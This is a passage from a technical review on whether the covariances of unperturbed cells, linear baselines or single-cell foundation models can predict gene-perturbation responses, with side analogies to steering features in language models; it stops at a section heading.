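An effect that observation cannot determine may still be partly predictable, because many of the functions that fit the data equally well would almost never result from training. If trained models share regularities, such as a tendency for features with crowded decoder directions to disturb more later features, simple statistics could predict side effects better than chance across many features, even if they could not determine the effect of any single one. Observation alone cannot establish such a regularity, so researchers would have to steer a number of features and test the pattern on held-out ones.

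## Predicting gene responses from the covariance of undisturbed cells

Perturb-seq screens include thousands of control cells, so researchers can test the formula $\Delta X = \Sigma u$ directly by computing the covariance matrix from the controls alone and comparing its columns with the measured effects of the perturbations. Kuznets-Speck and colleagues ran this test with CIPHER on 11 datasets, which cover 4,234 perturbations and over 1.36 million cells according to their abstract. Ten of the datasets are Perturb-seq screens, eight using CRISPR interference and two using CRISPR activation, and the eleventh measures expression by imaging. The researchers kept only perturbations with at least 100 cells and genes with an average of more than one count per cell.

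### How CIPHER makes and scores a prediction

When the experimenters target gene $i$, the predicted response is column $\Sigma_i$ of the covariance matrix times a single number, $u_i$. The theory doesn't supply this number, because nobody knows in advance how hard a guide RNA pushes in the formula's units. Kuznets-Speck and colleagues therefore choose the value that best fits the observed response:

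$$u_i^* = \frac{\Sigma_i\cdot\Delta X}{\Sigma_i\cdot\Sigma_i}$$

They score the result by how much of the response it accounts for. Substituting $u_i^*$ into the score simplifies it:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|\Delta X - \Sigma_i u_i^*\|^2}{\|\Delta X\|^2} = \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the covariance column and the observed response. A score of 1 means that the two are proportional, and a score of 0.5 means that they are 45 degrees apart.

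The score therefore ignores the size of the response and its overall sign. If the covariance column is $(4, 2, 1)$, observed responses of $(-8, -4, -2)$ and $(0.8, 0.4, 0.2)$ both score 1, although expression of all three genes falls in the first case and rises slightly in the second. The test does cover which genes change most relative to the others and which move in opposite directions.

A forecast made before the experiment would have to get $u_i$ from somewhere else. One option is the expected fall in the target's own expression, which earlier knockdowns suggest. The formula then gives

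$$\Delta X_j = \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,\Delta X_i$$

The fraction is the slope from regressing gene $j$ on gene $i$ across control cells, so it would correspond to a probe coefficient in a language model. Using it would test the predicted size and sign of the response as well as its shape.

### Simulated networks

Kuznets-Speck and colleagues began with simulations in which they knew the true interactions. In a linear network of 300 genes, the prediction error was low when the interactions were weak and rose once they became strong enough to make the network unstable.

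They also simulated ten genes that regulate one another through Hill functions, S-shaped curves that level off as the regulator becomes abundant. The prediction error grew with the size of the push and with the number of genes pushed at once. It was lowest when the system was effectively linear and highest where the network was switching between states. The simulations had no noise, and the predictions came from the network's equations, so the errors came from assuming linearity. The simulations therefore didn't test how well predictions based on recorded fluctuations would work.

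In the last simulation, the genes formed two groups of ten, and each gene activated its own group and inhibited the other. CIPHER matched the response to knocking out one gene almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1.0. But this network switches between two collective states, so nearly all of its variation follows one pattern, and a fitted multiple of that pattern will match any response that shifts the balance between the groups.

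### What the shuffling control rules out

On the real screens, some perturbations scored close to 1, though scores varied between datasets. To check that the covariances mattered, Kuznets-Speck and colleagues shuffled each gene's counts among the control cells. This preserved each gene's average and variance but destroyed its association with other genes, and performance fell 11-fold.

The drop is large, but the shuffled baseline is easy to beat. After shuffling, the only sizeable entry left in column $i$ is the variance of gene $i$, so the baseline predicts that only the target changes. Its score is the target's share of the total squared response, which is small whenever many genes respond. A prediction in which commonly responding genes move together would beat it, even if that prediction were the same for every target.

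Two other comparisons would be harder tests. One uses the real covariance matrix but takes the wrong gene's column, and the other uses the average response to other perturbations, with its own fitted scale. Kuznets-Speck and colleagues use the wrong gene's column only with shuffled covariances and don't report the average response with a fitted scale. The two-variable system with a soft mode from the previous section shows why these comparisons matter. Its exact scores, each with the best-fitting scale, are as follows.

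| Prediction | Score for a push to $x_1$ | Score for a push to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct column of $\Sigma$ | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Correct column, covariances removed | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Wrong column of $\Sigma$ | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| True response to the other push | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The correct column easily beats the version without covariances. But for the push to $x_1$, the wrong column does slightly better than the correct one, and reusing the other response does almost as well. A prediction with a fitted scale can therefore score high even if it contains almost no information about the particular target.

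The real data are somewhat similar, since a typical response involved only about three patterns. Datasets whose responses involved fewer patterns had higher scores, and a straight line through the dataset averages accounts for 75% of the variation in score. In the dataset with the highest scores, most responses followed a single pattern. When one pattern dominates, the columns of $\Sigma$ are nearly proportional to one another, so CIPHER may score highest on datasets where it distinguishes least between genes.

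Kuznets-Speck and colleagues found that the dominant patterns mostly involve protein production and the cell's general upkeep, and they suggest that perturbations spread through these shared processes. Part of the explanation could also be technical, because their analysis uses raw counts and sequencing captures more RNA from some cells than from others. Suppose the count of gene $j$ in a cell is $s\,m_j$, where $s$ is the amount of RNA captured from that cell and $m_j$ is the same in every cell. The covariance of genes $i$ and $j$ is then $\mathrm{Var}(s)\,m_i m_j$, so every column of the covariance matrix is proportional to $m$. If the perturbed cells yield 10% less RNA on average, the response is also proportional to $m$. CIPHER would then score 1 for every target, even though no gene regulates any other. Real cells are not this simple, but rescaling each cell to the same total count would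 show how much of the score depends on this effect.

### Naming the perturbed gene

Running the method backwards gives better evidence that covariances contain information about individual genes. Kuznets-Speck and colleagues used a response and the covariance matrix to infer which gene the experimenters had targeted. They estimated $u = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta X$, then refined the 200 leading candidates using a Bayesian model with a prior that most entries are zero. The true target usually ranked near the top. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a true target outranks another gene, was 0.92.

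Two details weaken this result. When the true target was not among the 200 candidates, it was added. More importantly, the response includes the target's own change, which is often a strong clue to the target's identity even without covariances. Across the ten screens, real covariances identified targets better than shuffled ones, but the one-sided p-value was 0.042, compared with about 0.001 in the test of response shape.

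On a screen of retinal cells, Kuznets-Speck and colleagues compared CIPHER with a regression model, an autoencoder and GEARS. Only CIPHER never did worse than predicting no change. It couldn't have done worse, because its fit can set $u_i = 0$, whereas the other methods had to predict the size of the change. They also emphasise that CIPHER has one free parameter while the others have about a million. However, that parameter is fitted anew for each perturbation, using the response that CIPHER is supposed to predict.

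### Pairs of genes and other laboratories' cells

Two of the datasets include cells in which guides target two genes at once. For these cells, CIPHER fits two numbers, $u_i$ and $u_j$, to the response. This joint fit usually beat an additive version, and Kuznets-Speck and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the gene pairs interact. But the joint fit can't do worse, because it can use any values of the two numbers, including those in the additive version. Its prediction, $\Sigma_i u_i + \Sigma_j u_j$, is still a sum of two single-gene effects. A better fit could simply mean that the guides had stronger or weaker effects in doubly targeted cells than in singly targeted ones.

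The transfer tests are more informative because they at least use covariances from different cells. Kuznets-Speck and colleagues took covariance matrices from two studies of neurons and applied them to the perturbations in a third. They report "strong correlation" with an $R^2$ of 0.73. Their plot compares each perturbation's score under the covariances from the other studies with its score under the third study's own, so the 0.73 appears to measure how well the two sets of scores agree, not how accurate the predictions were. The third study's own covariances gave somewhat better predictions.

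Covariances from other cell types predicted the responses much less well, but still better than shuffled covariances. Likewise, in tissue samples, covariances from cell types in the embryonic membranes around the brain, many of them related to neurons, mostly matched the neurons' responses better than covariances from lung or intestinal organoids did. Within the intestinal data, covariances from neurons matched best.

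So covariance structure seems to be a repeatable property of a cell type, which would be useful for forecasting. But this result doesn't show that the structure is specific to each target. Cells of the same type also have similar average expression and similar main patterns of variation, and either similarity could produce the result.

### Predicting effects from a family of causal graphs

Statisticians tried to predict the effects of gene perturbations from observational data well before Perturb-seq. Several causal graphs usually fit the same data equally well, so Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, estimate the effect under each graph and report all the estimates.

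*Joint estimation of causal effects from observational and intervention gene expression data* summarises the method, called IDA. An algorithm first looks for correlations that vanish once other genes are held constant, which narrows down the possible causal graphs. IDA then estimates the total effect of one gene on another in each remaining graph. Suppose two correlated genes, A and B, are the whole system, and regressing B on A gives a slope of 0.5. Raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5 if A drives B, but has no effect on B if B drives A. IDA reports both 0.5 and 0, while a covariance column gives a single answer and doesn't show that the direction is unknown. Data on more genes can sometimes settle the direction, because some arrangements of arrows produce a distinctive pattern of vanishing correlations.

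*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (2010) applied this approach to yeast, looking for pairs of genes in which deleting one has a large effect on the other. Finding strong pairs is a more modest goal than predicting a full response vector, and it suits a method that often gives only a lower bound on the size of an effect. IDA also assumes that no unmeasured factor drives several genes at once and that genes never influence each other in a loop. Both assumptions are doubtful in a cell.

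### Spreading effects through a network

A more common approach builds a network from associations between genes and spreads the effect of a perturbation along its links. As a baseline for GEARS, Roohani and colleagues adapted such a method from CellOracle, which infers a network of gene regulation and simulates changes in it. On held-out genes from two screens, with 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations, GEARS had 30–50% lower squared error than this baseline over the 20 genes that changed most. Across all genes, its predicted changes correlated more than twice as well with the observed ones. But GEARS learned from hundreds of measured knockdowns, so these margins partly reflect its additional data. It also beat the no-change baseline by similar margins, which suggests that spreading effects through the network added little.

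Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, tested the value of co-expression more directly, measuring the correlation between predicted and observed changes in expression on 509 held-out knockdowns in leukaemia cells. Gao built a graph from control cells only, linking each gene to at most 20 others whose correlation with it was above 0.3, and then spread the predictions across the graph in ten steps. Each step replaced a gene's predicted change with a blend of 30% of the original prediction and 70% of the average among its neighbours.

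| Prediction | Correlation with the observed change |
|---|---|
| GEARS | 0.076 |
| GEARS, spread over the co-expression graph | 0.103 |
| Average response to the 50 most similar training knockdowns | 0.211 |
| Average response to all training knockdowns | 0.267 |
| Average of similar responses, chosen using the true answer | 0.592 |

The score of 0.103 comes partly from GEARS, because the spreading starts from a GEARS prediction. The undisturbed cells added only 0.027. This gain was consistent across three training runs, but it may not reflect real regulation, because averaging over neighbours also smooths out noise.

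Retrieving known responses worked about twice as well. For each held-out knockdown, Gao found the training knockdowns for which GEARS made the most similar predictions and averaged their measured responses. Averaging over every training knockdown did better still, so selecting knockdowns by GEARS's predictions was worse than not selecting at all. When Gao instead selected them using the held-out knockdown's true response, the correlation reached 0.592. The training data therefore contained responses much like the held-out ones, and the difficulty was choosing which to use. Memory limits restricted the analysis to 30 cells per knockdown, which may have lowered all of these correlations.

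### Co-activation inside models of cells

Large neural networks trained on millions of cells might learn more from observational data than a correlation matrix captures. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, looked for signs of this in Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers that process a cell's genes somewhat as a language model processes words. SAEs trained on every layer produced 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT.

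Across all layers, the features formed 141 groups in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT, where features in the same group tend to be active together. Many groups correspond to familiar biology, such as the ones Kendiukhov identified in Geneformer's first layer for cell division, immune signalling, metabolism and protein production. Individual Geneformer features also affected the model's output in ways that matched their labels. When Kendiukhov ablated 50 features one at a time, the output typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes associated with the ablated feature as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was about 1, but that test replaced the real expression levels with a constant, which probably weakened the test.

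These ablations show how Geneformer computes, which may differ from how a cell works. To compare the two, Kendiukhov gave Geneformer gene expression data from cells in which CRISPR interference had reduced the activity of one of 100 genes. For 92 of the genes, at least one feature changed significantly. The targets included 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch particular genes on or off. If the features captured regulation, the features that changed should have involved genes that the factor is known to control, but this happened for only 3 of the 48.

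Training the SAEs on several tissues raised the number of factors that passed to five. But all five were new, and three that had passed before no longer did, which looks more like chance than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents which genes work together but hardly represents which genes control which.

The evidence for that conclusion is only suggestive. The database of known targets covers only a fraction of real regulation. Each knockdown also changed only 2.5 features on average, which gave few chances for a match. Geneformer received the results of each knockdown as input, so the test was easier in one respect than a forecast, because the model only had to organise a response that had already happened.

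### What measured perturbations add

Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Diffusions for Single-Cell Perturbation Modeling*, use perturbed cells to recover the direction of influence. Their model describes a cell as a noisy system that settles into a steady state. It resembles the linear system in the previous section, with a neural network in place of the matrix $A$. They fit one network to the control cells and all the perturbed populations together, assuming that each perturbation shifts the same underlying dynamics.

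To read off which genes influence which, they look for the linear system that best reproduces the network's responses. For each perturbation, they compute the initial push at the control state and the shift once the system has settled. Collecting these vectors as the columns of matrices $V$ and $L$ gives the estimate

$$\hat A = -V L^{+}$$

where $L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. They prove that if the true system is linear and the responses span every direction, $\hat A$ equals $A$ exactly. This requires at least as many different perturbations as genes.

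The earlier system in which $x_1$ drives $x_2$, but not the reverse, shows how this works. Pushing each variable by one unit makes $V$ the identity matrix, and the settled responses are the columns of $L$:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -L^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = A$$

We can now see that the top-right entry of $A$ is zero, which we could not tell from the covariance matrix. If we had measured only the push to $x_1$, we would know just that the rows of $A$ add up to −1 and 0, which is true of many other matrices.

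In this small example, the covariances and that single measured push would together be enough to determine $A$. In larger systems, the covariances still reduce the number of interventions needed by only one. For $d$ genes with linear dynamics and known noise, the covariance matrix removes more than half of the unknowns in $A$, leaving $d(d-1)/2$. After $k$ independent interventions with known pushes, $(d-k)(d-k-1)/2$ unknowns remain, which reaches zero only when $k = d-1$. Perfect knowledge of the covariances of 1,000 genes would thus reduce the number of interventions needed from 1,000 to 999. Further assumptions, such as that each gene directly influences only a few others, can lower this number much more.

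The estimates are imperfect even with a full set of interventions. Lorch and colleagues perturbed every gene in simulated linear networks of up to 1,000 genes. Their method then classified influences as positive, negative or absent. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93–0.98 when links were spread evenly and 0.74–0.84 when a few genes had most of the links, as is often proposed for real cells.

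They then applied the method to 1,000 genes in the leukaemia screen of Replogle and colleagues. For the 50 strongest predicted influences, perturbing the first gene was 4.78 times as likely as usual to change the second significantly. When they left the first gene's own perturbation out of training, the likelihood was still 2.71 times the usual level for the 25 strongest predictions, so interventions on some genes carried information about the effects of others. However, this test checks only whether the second gene changes, so it does not distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. To predict a whole response, the model must be trained on perturbations of each targeted gene, so it can predict the effects of new combinations of those genes but not the effect of a gene that nobody has yet perturbed.

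## Deep networks against averages and linear models in gene perturbation

Developers of several deep networks hope to use data from undisturbed cells to predict the effects of perturbing untested genes. They train a network on gene expression from millions of cells, most of them undisturbed, and then fine-tune it on a Perturb-seq screen. Biologists call these networks foundation models because the first stage is meant to serve many tasks. If undisturbed cells contain enough information about the effects of perturbations, a fine-tuned foundation model should beat a simple method that learns from the screen alone.

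In 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared seven networks with simple baselines. The networks were five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE), GEARS, and an autoencoder called CPA. They added a linear decoder to Geneformer, scBERT and UCE, which were not designed to predict the effects of perturbations, to convert each network's output into gene expression. They also supplied scBERT and UCE with the true expression of the targeted genes after the perturbation, which may have given these two an unfair advantage. They asked the networks' developers to review the code.

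### Pairs of genes

The first test used a screen by Norman and colleagues, who had raised the expression of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random splits and measured the error over the 1,000 genes most highly expressed in control cells.

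Every network had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which sums the changes that each of the two genes causes on its own, even though the networks used data on pairs and the baseline did not. Other error measures and other sets of genes gave the same overall result.

Adding works well here because interactions are uncommon. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues counted an interaction wherever a gene's measured expression differed from the additive forecast by more than noise could explain. At a false discovery rate of 5%, they found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%.

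A network could still be useful if it found those exceptions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this by counting an interaction as predicted wherever a network's prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold, and they tried every threshold. No network found interactions better than the no-change baseline did.

A forecast of no change can find interactions because it differs from the additive forecast. Suppose that activating A alone raises a gene's log expression by 2 and activating B alone raises it by 1. The additive forecast is a rise of 3 and the no-change forecast is 0, so the difference counts as a predicted interaction. If the true rise is 2, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, and the prediction counts as correct. Such "buffering" interactions made up 2.3% of all measured values, compared with 0.6% for synergistic ones, in which the joint effect exceeds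 the sum. A forecast that is too small everywhere therefore finds the more common kind. The networks also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were seldom right when they did.

*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) introduces PerturbedVAE, a later network that beat several simple baselines on the pairs in the Norman data. The additive baseline remained competitive on those pairs, as expected when so few combinations interact.

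### A linear model for untested genes

Predicting the effect of targeting a gene is harder when the screen has never targeted it, because there are no single effects to add. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this task on three CRISPR interference datasets. Two came from leukaemia cells, one published by Adamson and colleagues and one by Replogle and colleagues. The third, also from Replogle and colleagues, came from the retinal cell line RPE1. The held-out sets ranged from 24 to 210 genes.

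The baselines were the mean of the training perturbations and a linear model, which approximates the whole table of training results as

$$Y \approx G W P^\top + b$$

The table $Y$ has one row per measured gene and one column per training perturbation. The vector $b$, the mean baseline, holds each row's average, and the model adds it to every column. Each row of $G$ describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of $P$ does the same for a perturbation's target. The matrix $W$ has only 100 entries, which determine how the two descriptions combine.

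In the basic version, $G$ and $P$ both come from a principal component analysis of $Y$, which finds the ten patterns of change across genes that account for most of the variation between training perturbations. A gene's row in $G$ lists how strongly the gene takes part in each pattern. $P$ consists of the rows of $G$ for the targeted genes.

Least squares gives $W$ directly. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero yields $G^\top G\,W\,P^\top P = G^\top (Y-b)P$, and therefore

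$$W = (G^\top G)^{-1}\,G^\top (Y-b)\,P\,(P^\top P)^{-1}$$

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues add 0.1 to the diagonals of $G^\top G$ and $P^\top P$ before inverting them, to keep the solution stable. To predict the effect of a new target, they look up that gene's row in $G$ and use it as a new row of $P$. The new target must therefore be one of the measured genes.

An example with one pattern instead of ten illustrates the model's assumption. Suppose a screen measures genes A, B and C but activates only A and B. Relative to the average of the two results, activating A shifts the three genes by $(2, -2, 1)$ and activating B shifts them by $(-2, 2, -1)$. The single pattern, scaled to unit length, is $(2, -2, 1)/3$, so A, B and C have the descriptions 2/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Without the small stabilising term, the formula gives $W = 4.5$. The predicted shift from activating C is then $(1, -1, 0.5)$, half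 of A's, because C takes part in the pattern half as strongly as A.

The model thus assumes that genes that respond alike also have similar effects when perturbed. This assumption may hold for genes in the same protein complex. But a gene can respond strongly to a regulator without affecting the regulator or its other targets, as in the one-way system discussed earlier.

Even so, no deep network consistently beat this model or the mean. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues left out CPA, which cannot make predictions for new targets, and scFoundation, because the datasets lacked most of the genes it needs as input. They suggest that deep networks did well in earlier studies partly because they were compared with weak baselines. For instance, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation appears to have predicted no change for any new target.

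They also list the limits of their benchmark. It covers only four datasets, which they chose because the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them. They describe all the cells as cancer cell lines, although RPE1 is an immortalised line of normal retinal cells. They did not exclude perturbations that failed to change their own target's expression. They limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data.

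### Atlases of undisturbed cells and records of interventions

One can also use the linear model to compare sources of information by replacing $G$ or $P$ with numbers from elsewhere and fitting $W$ as before. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues first took gene descriptions for $G$ from scGPT and scFoundation, and target descriptions for $P$ from GEARS. With these, the linear model did at least as well as scGPT and GEARS did with their own decoders. It also beat the mean when using the descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation, but these did not consistently improve on the descriptions computed from the training screen.

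They then built $P$ from a separate screen, describing each target by ten numbers that summarise the effects of perturbing it in that screen. They used the leukaemia screen of Replogle and colleagues to make predictions for the Adamson data and the retinal cells, and the retinal screen to make predictions for the leukaemia cells. This was the only approach that consistently beat all the others. It was more accurate for genes that were more similar between the two cell lines. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues conclude that pretraining on atlases of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random descriptions, whereas pretraining on perturbation data improved the predictions. In an earlier preprint, *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects*, they suggested that the foundation models did poorly partly because their pretraining data were observational.

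This is the benchmark's most important result for steering. A language model's recorded activations correspond to the atlas, and a log of earlier steering runs corresponds to the perturbation data. The decoder was linear in both cases, so a better architecture cannot explain the advantage of the perturbation data.

One weakness of the comparison is that the atlas descriptions replaced $G$ in the model, while the data from the other screen replaced $P$. A more important one is that the winning description of a target came from perturbing the same gene in another screen, so the target was new only to the test dataset. For the Adamson data, the other screen even used the same cell line. The result therefore shows that known effects carry over to another setting, but not that the effects of some genes can be used to predict those of others. A gene also keeps its identity from one cell line to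 the next, whereas a feature in one language model may have no clear counterpart in another.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, tested the value of pretraining on the atlas by fine-tuning scGPT from its pretrained weights and from random weights, using ten training runs on each of three datasets. The average correlation between predicted and observed changes differed by only 0.004 (p = 0.89). Removing the transformer from the version that started from random weights changed the correlation by 0.02, which was also not significant, and made training about 20 times faster.

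On the same measure, the mean baseline beat scGPT by 0.10 and GEARS by 0.07. Wong and colleagues then improved the baseline without training by setting the target gene's own expression to zero for CRISPR interference and to twice its average for CRISPR activation. This "CRISPR-informed mean" beat scGPT by 0.11 and GEARS by 0.08. Over the 20 genes that changed most, the margins were 0.03 and 0.10, although GEARS did slightly better on the Norman data. The statistical tests treat repeated training runs on fixed test sets as independent samples, so they do not measure how the results would vary with other genes. But cross-validation with different test genes gave similar results.

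Wong and colleagues also found that the version of the Adamson data distributed with GEARS, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used too, mislabels some perturbed cells as controls. Correcting the labels made little difference to performance.

The atlases look better in larger screens. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 600 models. Most of its comparisons use a deliberately simple predictor, which finds the training targets whose descriptions are most similar to the new target's and averages their measured responses. Because only the description varies, this compares descriptions more directly than swapping $G$ and $P$ does.

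They also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the Norman data. But on four cell lines with about 2,000 perturbations each, gene descriptions from scGPT and a similar model, AIDO.Cell, clearly beat descriptions computed by principal component analysis of the control cells. Descriptions based on prior biological knowledge did better still, with the best using networks of interacting proteins. In leukaemia cells, the best description closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline's error and the estimated experimental error.

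So data from undisturbed cells can help if there are enough measured perturbations to combine them with. The predictor of Cole and colleagues uses these data to help choose which measured responses to average, but the responses come from interventions. The prior knowledge isn't purely observational either, because databases of protein interactions and gene functions summarise decades of laboratory experiments. Whether foundation models have an advantage also depends on the scoring method, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as still open.

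*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether correlations in undisturbed cells can predict perturbation responses. It forecasts the response to a new target by averaging the responses to all the training perturbations, giving more weight to targets whose expression correlated with the new target's in control cells. The table compares this forecast with several others. Scores are correlations between predicted and observed changes, averaged over four cell lines. The last column covers only targets whose responses were unlike every training response (cosine similarity below 0.5).

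| Forecast | All held-out targets | Targets with unusual responses |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a random training perturbation | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| Average training response | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| Average weighted by correlation in control cells | 0.258 | 0.073 |
| CPA | 0.384 | 0.117 |
| Linear (ridge) regression on the best network's inputs | 0.398 | 0.159 |
| Best deep network (STATE decoder with Tahoe-x1) | 0.438 | 0.140 |

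Weighting by correlation added 0.001. But this is a weak way to use correlations, because a weighted average of about 400 responses stays close to the plain average unless a few weights dominate. Using only the few most correlated targets would be a stronger test.

The best network did far better than the average and came close to the 0.470 correlation between two halves of the same experimental data. But Zhang and colleagues had trained it on every perturbation in the three other cell lines, so its training data included the effects of the held-out targets in those lines. The linear regression also used this information, through the target descriptions that the network had learned. Like the best model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, both mainly applied known effects to new cells.

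### Predictions that hardly vary

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that, for most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary between perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements. Two haemoglobin genes repeatedly appeared among the networks' top predicted interactions. The single perturbations had strong effects on these genes, but most of the networks predicted almost no change in them, so their forecasts fell far below the additive one.

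Li and colleagues found the same tendency in their larger benchmark of 13 methods on 25 datasets. Fine-tuning pulled the foundation models' predictions towards a dataset-wide average, and scGPT moved closer to that average the longer it trained. The models also underestimated synergy between pairs of genes.

Some of this is what one should expect from a forecaster with limited information. Let $\Delta$ be a gene's response and $d$ the available description of the target. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is $\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid d]$, and

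$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid d]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta \mid d)\big]$$

If the description accounts for 20% of the variance in the real responses, the best forecasts have only 20% of that variance. If it accounts for none, the best forecast is always the mean, so training on squared error pushes the network towards a constant. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reduced this collapse towards the mean by changing the loss to give more weight to the genes that respond to each perturbation.

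However, limited information does not explain why some networks did worse than the mean. An ideal forecaster with a useless description would match the mean, so those networks must have had other faults, such as fitting noise in the training data or predicting the wrong constant.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause inside a more recent network, STATE. Its decoder takes 64 control cells, adds a vector representing the target to each cell's description, and passes the cells through eight attention blocks. The first attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every cell, and the direction of that vector determines which response the decoder predicts. They showed this by replacing one perturbation's direction with another's, much like the edits researchers make in language models. They used pairs of perturbations whose responses were dissimilar and normally predicted well by the decoder.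 In 66 of 73 pairs for one version of the network and all 24 for another, the prediction after the swap was closer to the measured response of the perturbation that supplied the direction.

These directions occupy a small space, since projecting the layer's output onto at most 32 of its 328 dimensions, chosen from the training perturbations, left the average accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues argue that predictions will be poor for targets whose responses need other directions. Consistent with this, accuracy fell steadily as the true response became less similar to the nearest training response, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.92. They suggest this is why simple baselines can match such networks.

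The bottleneck is at most a partial explanation. The table shows that CPA and the linear regression also lose most of their accuracy on unusual responses, although neither passes its forecasts through the attention layer. The regression beats the decoder on these targets, so the decoder may lower accuracy somewhat further. Noise probably contributes too. A weak response measured in few cells is mostly noise, which resembles no training response and which no method can predict. In one cell line, the least accurate forecasts were mostly for weak responses.

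The bottleneck also doesn't explain the nearly constant predictions from 2025. Zhang and colleagues used scGPT only to describe control cells and replaced its original decoder with STATE's, and they did not examine the internal workings of GEARS or scFoundation. The swaps show that STATE's predictions do change with the target. In both cases the predictions vary less than the real responses, but the mechanism inside the older networks remains unknown.

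The dependence on training responses can help identify which forecasts are likely to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each predicted response to the nearest training response, which requires no new experiment. This distance ranked the forecasts by accuracy almost as well as the distance from the true response to the nearest training response did (average correlations of 0.81 and 0.88, ignoring sign). The tenth of forecasts closest to a training response were about twice as accurate as average. The measure was less reliable when they removed a whole family of genes from training.

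### Carrying known effects to new cells

If an intervention's effects in other settings provide most of the information needed to predict its effect in a new one, a simple method may be enough. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting how a new cell type or species would respond to stimuli, such as interferon and bacterial infection, that had already been measured in others. The results therefore do not extend directly to untested genes.

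Their method first averages the other cell types' responses, giving more weight to types whose undisturbed expression is most similar to the new type's. It then scales this average to the response strength expected from the new type's undisturbed expression. Finally, it adjusts the spread of each gene's values across cells. On an interferon dataset, adding the plain average response explained 81% of the variation in average expression over the 100 genes that responded most. Scaling it raised this to 87%, about the same as the deep network scGen, and weighting by similarity raised it to 92%. Across four datasets, the full method was significantly better than scGen on eight of nine measures.

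Data from undisturbed cells are much more useful to Sun and colleagues than in the correlation-weighted forecast of Zhang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues use the data to adjust a response to the same stimulus, whereas Zhang and colleagues use them to guess which other targets would have a similar effect.

Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, apply a linear method called BiPert to gene knockdowns. They approximate the effect of perturbation $p$ in cell line $\ell$ as

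$$y_{p,\ell} \approx V_\ell U_p$$

The vector $U_p$ describes the perturbation, comes from its measured effects in other cell lines, and is the same in every line. The matrix $V_\ell$, fitted by least squares to the knockdowns already measured in the new line, converts $U_p$ into changes in gene expression. The method therefore resembles the linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues with $P$ taken from another screen, except that each cell line has its own conversion matrix.

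BiPert's predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the measured effects across four cell lines when 80% of the knockdowns in a new line were available for fitting and the rest were held out. COMPASS-X, an earlier linear method that lets cell lines differ in only one direction, scored 0.38. On a harder pair of cell lines, BiPert scored 0.25 and COMPASS-X scored 0.12.

Most of this accuracy is available before anyone experiments on the new cell line, because it comes from earlier knockdowns of the same genes in other lines. Averaging a knockdown's effects in those lines gave a correlation of 0.32. A version of BiPert that starts from this average and learns a small correction reached 0.355 after ten measured knockdowns in the new line, and the standard version reached 0.395 after 100.

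Deep networks beat linear methods in some tests. TabICL, a general-purpose network for tables of data, scored 0.48 on the four lines when given six sets of outside knowledge about genes, slightly more than BiPert. Sharma and Zelezniak also studied the reverse problem of identifying which gene someone knocked down, and compared a linear method with a deep network called ExPert. In new cell lines, the linear method placed the right gene among its top ten candidates 54% of the time, compared with 43% for ExPert. But when ExPert's training data included cells from the same donor under a different condition, ExPert succeeded 75% of the time and the linear method 44%.

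## Whether the simple baselines win because of how predictions are scored

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found no deep network that consistently beat their simple baselines, but other researchers attribute much of that result to the scoring. They argue that the usual scores depend mostly on how well a forecast captures the response that perturbations have in common, so a network's score improves little when it also predicts the effects particular to each gene. The dispute mixes three questions: whether the mean is a strong predictor, whether a metric can detect effects specific to one perturbation, and whether any model predicts those effects well enough to be useful.

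### The response that perturbations share

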